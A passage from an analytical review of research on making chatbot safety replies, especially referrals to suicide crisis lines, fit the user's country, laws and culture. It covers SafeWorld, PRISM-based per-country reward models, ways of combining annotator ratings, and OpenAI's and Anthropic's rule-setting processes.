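Training on local prompts alone worked best on both kinds of harm. When the researchers used imitation without DPO, the differences were much smaller, and the mixed data did best on local prompts. The result is encouraging for developers who collect local data, but it needs to be replicated.

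GPT-4 chose the preferred replies and also graded the finished chatbot. Native speakers who graded a sample rated 56.7% of the original chatbot's replies harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. After training, the native speakers' figure fell to 30.5% and GPT-4's to 14.4%. Human ratings therefore also show an improvement, but GPT-4's rates were only about half as high as the native speakers'.

Aakanksha and colleagues give a question about suicide as their example of a global harm. A reply should withhold methods everywhere, but where it tells the user to get help should depend on where they live. A developer who sorted prompts this way could label self-harm "global" and never collect the local data these replies need.

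### Norms and laws from 50 countries

Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, trained a chatbot on guidelines about particular places, such as the Chinese norm against giving someone a green hat. They worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 norms and laws for each of the 50 most populous countries. Language models and then crowdworkers checked them. With regional and ethnic variations added, the collection reached 7,447 norms and 6,652 public policies.
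2. GPT-4-turbo wrote questions that called for different kinds of reply. If a scenario breaks a guideline in a named place, the chatbot should point that out. If no place is named, it should cover the main places where the scenario would cause trouble. It should decline to rank cultures, and it should answer harmless questions without a warning.
3. For each training question, a language model wrote a good reply and a bad one. Some bad replies used the correct guideline but responded in the wrong way, for instance by leaving out the warning. Others responded in the right way but cited a false guideline. This gave 45,746 pairs.
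4. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO, leaving out any guideline that appeared in the test.

| Model | Relevant guidelines that it mentioned | Mentioned guidelines that were relevant | Mentioned guidelines that a web search confirmed | Right kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 38.0% | 16.2% | 61.7% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, given the relevant guidelines | 50.7% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 33.2% |
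| Trained model | 52.1% | 14.9% | 62.8% | 47.3% |

The trained model chose the right kind of reply far more often than GPT-4-turbo and mentioned more of the relevant guidelines. It was slightly worse at leaving out irrelevant ones, so the abstract overstates the results when it claims a large lead on every dimension. Training narrowed one regional gap. GPT-4o mentioned 9.1 percentage points more of the relevant guidelines for Western countries than for others, while the trained model mentioned 3.0 points more. The trained model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 56.8% before training to 56.6% after.

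The middle row of the table is the most useful for crisis lines. Even with the relevant guidelines in its prompt, GPT-4-turbo mentioned only about half of them. Current models probably do better, but a developer that puts a local crisis line in the prompt shouldn't assume that the chatbot will mention it. The developer could train the chatbot to do so with pairs in which the prompt lists a service, the good reply gives it, and the bad reply omits it or substitutes an American one. That would teach the chatbot to use whatever number is in the prompt, so the developer wouldn't have to retrain it when the number changes.

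What a model memorises about the law can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Yin and colleagues write that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter although some states allow it, but India's constitution leaves the matter to the states. A model trained in 2024 would be out of date on Pakistan's law, which has made attempting suicide a crime again.

A more serious objection is that this kind of training could make chatbots enforce unjust laws. Yin and colleagues define legal safety as abiding by government policies, and they train the model to identify any violations in a scenario. In a country that punishes suicide attempts, a chatbot that applied this training mechanically would tell a suicidal user that they were planning a crime.

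With this method, a developer could write good replies that use the law only to decide whom to suggest calling, and bad replies that reproach the user. Someone still has to decide which laws to treat this way, and a list of exceptions drawn up in California also imposes on other countries. An exception for laws against attempted suicide is easy to defend because the evidence doesn't suggest that punishment saves lives. People will disagree more about exceptions for laws on speech or assisted dying.

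Choosing the 50 most populous countries also leaves out Tonga, Grenada and the Maldives, which were all on the WHO's list of places where attempting suicide is illegal. This gap is fairly easy to close for laws and phone numbers, because a small country needs only a checked entry for each fact, rather than thousands of annotators.

### What later work adds

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material for ten countries in their own languages. It also tests models from local developers, to see whether training on regional text gives a model knowledge of a culture as well as fluency. None of the ten countries is in Africa or Latin America. One is the United Arab Emirates, where attempting suicide was illegal when the WHO counted such countries in 2023.

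*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, scores how well chatbots' replies fit a child's country. Replies to harmless prompts scored well for every country. On sensitive subjects, including self-harm, scores varied much more between models, especially for Pakistan and India. Every model scored highest for Nigeria. Developers therefore can't assume that a chatbot that handles everyday subjects well in Lahore will also respond well to a child there who mentions self-harm.

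Training on local text seems to help with culture in general. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites evidence that models trained in a culture's dominant language give replies that suit that culture better. As an example of a downside, it cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that filtered US-specific views out of its training data. The resulting model did worse on tests of fit with American views. A company with one model for the whole world may face such trade-offs repeatedly.

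*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) applies DPO to distinct global and local sets of questions and concludes that adapting to a culture involves both knowledge and values. Replies about self-harm also involve both, because they combine local facts with norms.

### Whose ratings count, and how to combine them

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of annotators matters compared with what developers do with their ratings. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot replies on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, emotional awareness and stereotyping. The replies came from a model without safety training and answered prompts related to gender. Paying the participants cost about $6,000, or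 22 cents per rating.

Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings. For toxicity, the estimate is compatible with participants in Germany having from about 20% lower to 7% higher odds of giving a higher rating. However, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. A developer who recruited by country alone could have missed both effects. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, and none of these ratings depended on local services, so the result is weak evidence about countries such as Kenya or about topics such as crisis lines.

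The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models with DPO on ratings from different groups, though not from different countries. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores and agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 replies. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to liberals' than to conservatives', they would also favour the models trained on liberals' ratings.

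How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each reply | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep the first rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. Some of that advantage could come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings. But averaging, which leaves one rating per reply just as majority voting does, did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so majority voting seems to discard useful information. Majority voting was also at a disadvantage here because three people choosing from five answers will often produce no majority. Requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the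 replies, which may explain why it did poorly.

More detailed ratings helped too. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing individual ratings. It also advises developers to define the population they want to serve and recruit annotators by quota to match it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) hypothesizes that combining preferences into one score makes reward models overconfident where people disagree. Its evidence comes from one dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, where a two-to-one split may only mean that an annotator misread the post.

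None of this corrects a mistaken assumption about the user. The US line still wins in the theory section's invented example, even if the developer keeps every rating.

### A reward model for each country

One suggestion in the theory section was to give a reward model the user's country as an input. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instead trained a separate reward model for each country, so a developer would have to choose the right one for each user. They used data from participants from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa in PRISM, the collection of live conversations described earlier.

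Their method starts with a general reward model trained on a broad set of preferences:

1. The general model scores both replies in each comparison from the chosen country.
2. A filter removes comparisons in which the general model already agrees with the participant, since they teach it little about the country. Between a third and a half of the data remains.
3. Each remaining comparison gets a weight:

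W = min(exp((r(y₊) − r(y₋)) / β), 1)

4. A copy of the general model trains on these comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty multiplied by W.

Here r is the general model's score, y₊ is the reply the participant preferred, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. The weight shrinks as the general model's disagreement with the participant grows. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a mistake or an extreme view than from a subtle cultural difference.

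That reasoning fails for local facts. Suppose a participant in Kenya prefers a reply with a Kenyan crisis line, but the general model scores the US line 1.39 points higher. With β at 1, the comparison gets a weight of 0.25. If the gap is 2.94 points, the weight drops to 0.05, so the correction has less effect when the model's American default is stronger. A developer could avoid this by giving full weight to comparisons that depend on a fact someone has checked.

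The table shows how often the reward models chose the reply that participants had preferred, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | OpenAssistant reward model | Tülu 3 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
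| Filter and weights, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

With the smaller OpenAssistant model, the full method beat ordinary training by 1.3 points. With the newer Tülu 3, it did about one point worse than ordinary training, and using weights alone brought almost no improvement. The "up to 7 points" in the abstract matches the gain for Mexico in one version of the method. Filtering alone did worse than guessing, probably because the model learned to contradict the general model.

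Oh and colleagues also looked separately at the comparisons where participants had disagreed with the general model. The tuned OpenAssistant version sided with the participants in 28.7% of them. They don't treat a higher figure as necessarily better, because a model that always took the unusual side would be skewed. But if the general model defaults to US crisis lines, these are the comparisons a developer most needs the tuned model to learn.

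**Small samples.** The researchers accepted countries with just over 20 participants and held back 15% of participants for testing. For the smallest country, that could mean three or four people, so a "national" preference might be one person's taste. A common statistical remedy is to move the estimate away from the global average only as far as the data justifies:

estimate = (n × country rate + k × global rate) / (n + k)

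Here n is the number of people from the country, and k sets how much local evidence it takes to outweigh the global rate. If 70% of 20 people in a country want a chatbot to suggest telling family, compared with 50% worldwide, and k is 80, the estimate for that country is 54%. This makes estimates for countries with few respondents less dependent on who happened to be recruited, but it also makes those countries look more like everyone else. The method makes no sense for phone numbers, where one verified answer should override any average.

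### Why agreement with surveys is weak evidence

Oh and colleagues also tested their reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. They scored each possible answer as if it were a chatbot's reply, then compared the scores with the percentage of people who chose each answer. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the result rose from 83.0 to 92.6 for Chile, from 84.0 to 92.5 for Mexico and from 82.9 to 91.9 for Canada, but fell slightly for Australia. The researchers tested only these four countries, partly because their method had already done best there on PRISM, so the average gain probably overstates how well the method works elsewhere.

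Even a perfect match with survey answers would be weak evidence that a reward model judges crisis replies well. On one question, 79% of Chileans approved of the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba. A reward model could reproduce that figure without having learned any Chilean crisis line numbers. It also scores well for dividing its support between answers when the public is divided, but it should not divide its support between a working crisis number and a useless one. And a person's opinion on foreign policy doesn't reveal whether they would want to be told "tell your parents" during a crisis.

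Another problem is that the PRISM comparisons used in training were in English, while many people in Chile or Mexico would write to a chatbot in Spanish.

### Stereotyping and location privacy

Training by nationality can turn an average into a stereotype, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. A model shouldn't advise a Mexican teenager who fears her parents to confide in them just because most Mexican participants liked that advice. But treating every user alike also relies on a stereotype if the default user is American. A reasonable compromise is to use the user's country to identify relevant services and laws, and to learn about the user's family and beliefs from the conversation.

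Any system that adapts to the user's country has to know it, which raises a privacy concern. A record linking a suicidal message to a place could endanger the user where attempting suicide is a crime. The developer can reduce the risk by using only the country and deleting it after choosing a service. Users should also be able to decline to share their country and get a link to an international directory instead.

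### Written rules

A developer can also write rules for what the chatbot should do in each country. OpenAI says that when someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers users in the United States to 988, users in Britain to Samaritans, and everyone else to Find A Helpline, an international directory. OpenAI says this logic is "built into model behavior", so it should not depend entirely on the separate helpline messages described in the previous section.

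The rule is much easier to inspect than thousands of rankings, and only two services need their own entries. When the user's country is unknown, the directory is the safer default.

OpenAI sets out its broader rules in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says ChatGPT should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

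An earlier revision of OpenAI's Model Spec narrowed its rule on illegal activity. According to thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the old version said the model should not "promote, facilitate or engage" in illegal activity, while the new one said it should not actively do things that violate the law. The change gives the model more room to explain a law or help someone threatened by it. But neither wording specifies which country's law applies when the user, the developer and the server are in different countries.

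Another question is who writes the rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec. According to OwnYourAI's summary, participants lived in 19 countries and ranked four possible replies to each prompt. OpenAI turned the results into proposed guidelines, reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement with the existing rules, and a change to the rules on political content but not to those on crisis lines.

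A thousand people in 19 countries is about 53 per country, which is enough to find a widely shared objection but too few to map opinion within each country. OpenAI also decided which changes to make, so the public's role was only advisory.

Anthropic has experimented with giving the public a larger part in drafting a model's "constitution", the list of written principles it is trained to follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public contributed through Polis, an online deliberation platform. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance, as the original form of this method does, bypasses human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Public drafting answers part of that objection, but the adopted principles still apply to people who disagreed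 with them.

A shared rule can work for crisis lines even when the right reply differs by country. People in Ohio and Nairobi can both accept the principle "give a service that the user can reach". Advice about telling parents is harder to write as a single rule, because people disagree about the principle itself.
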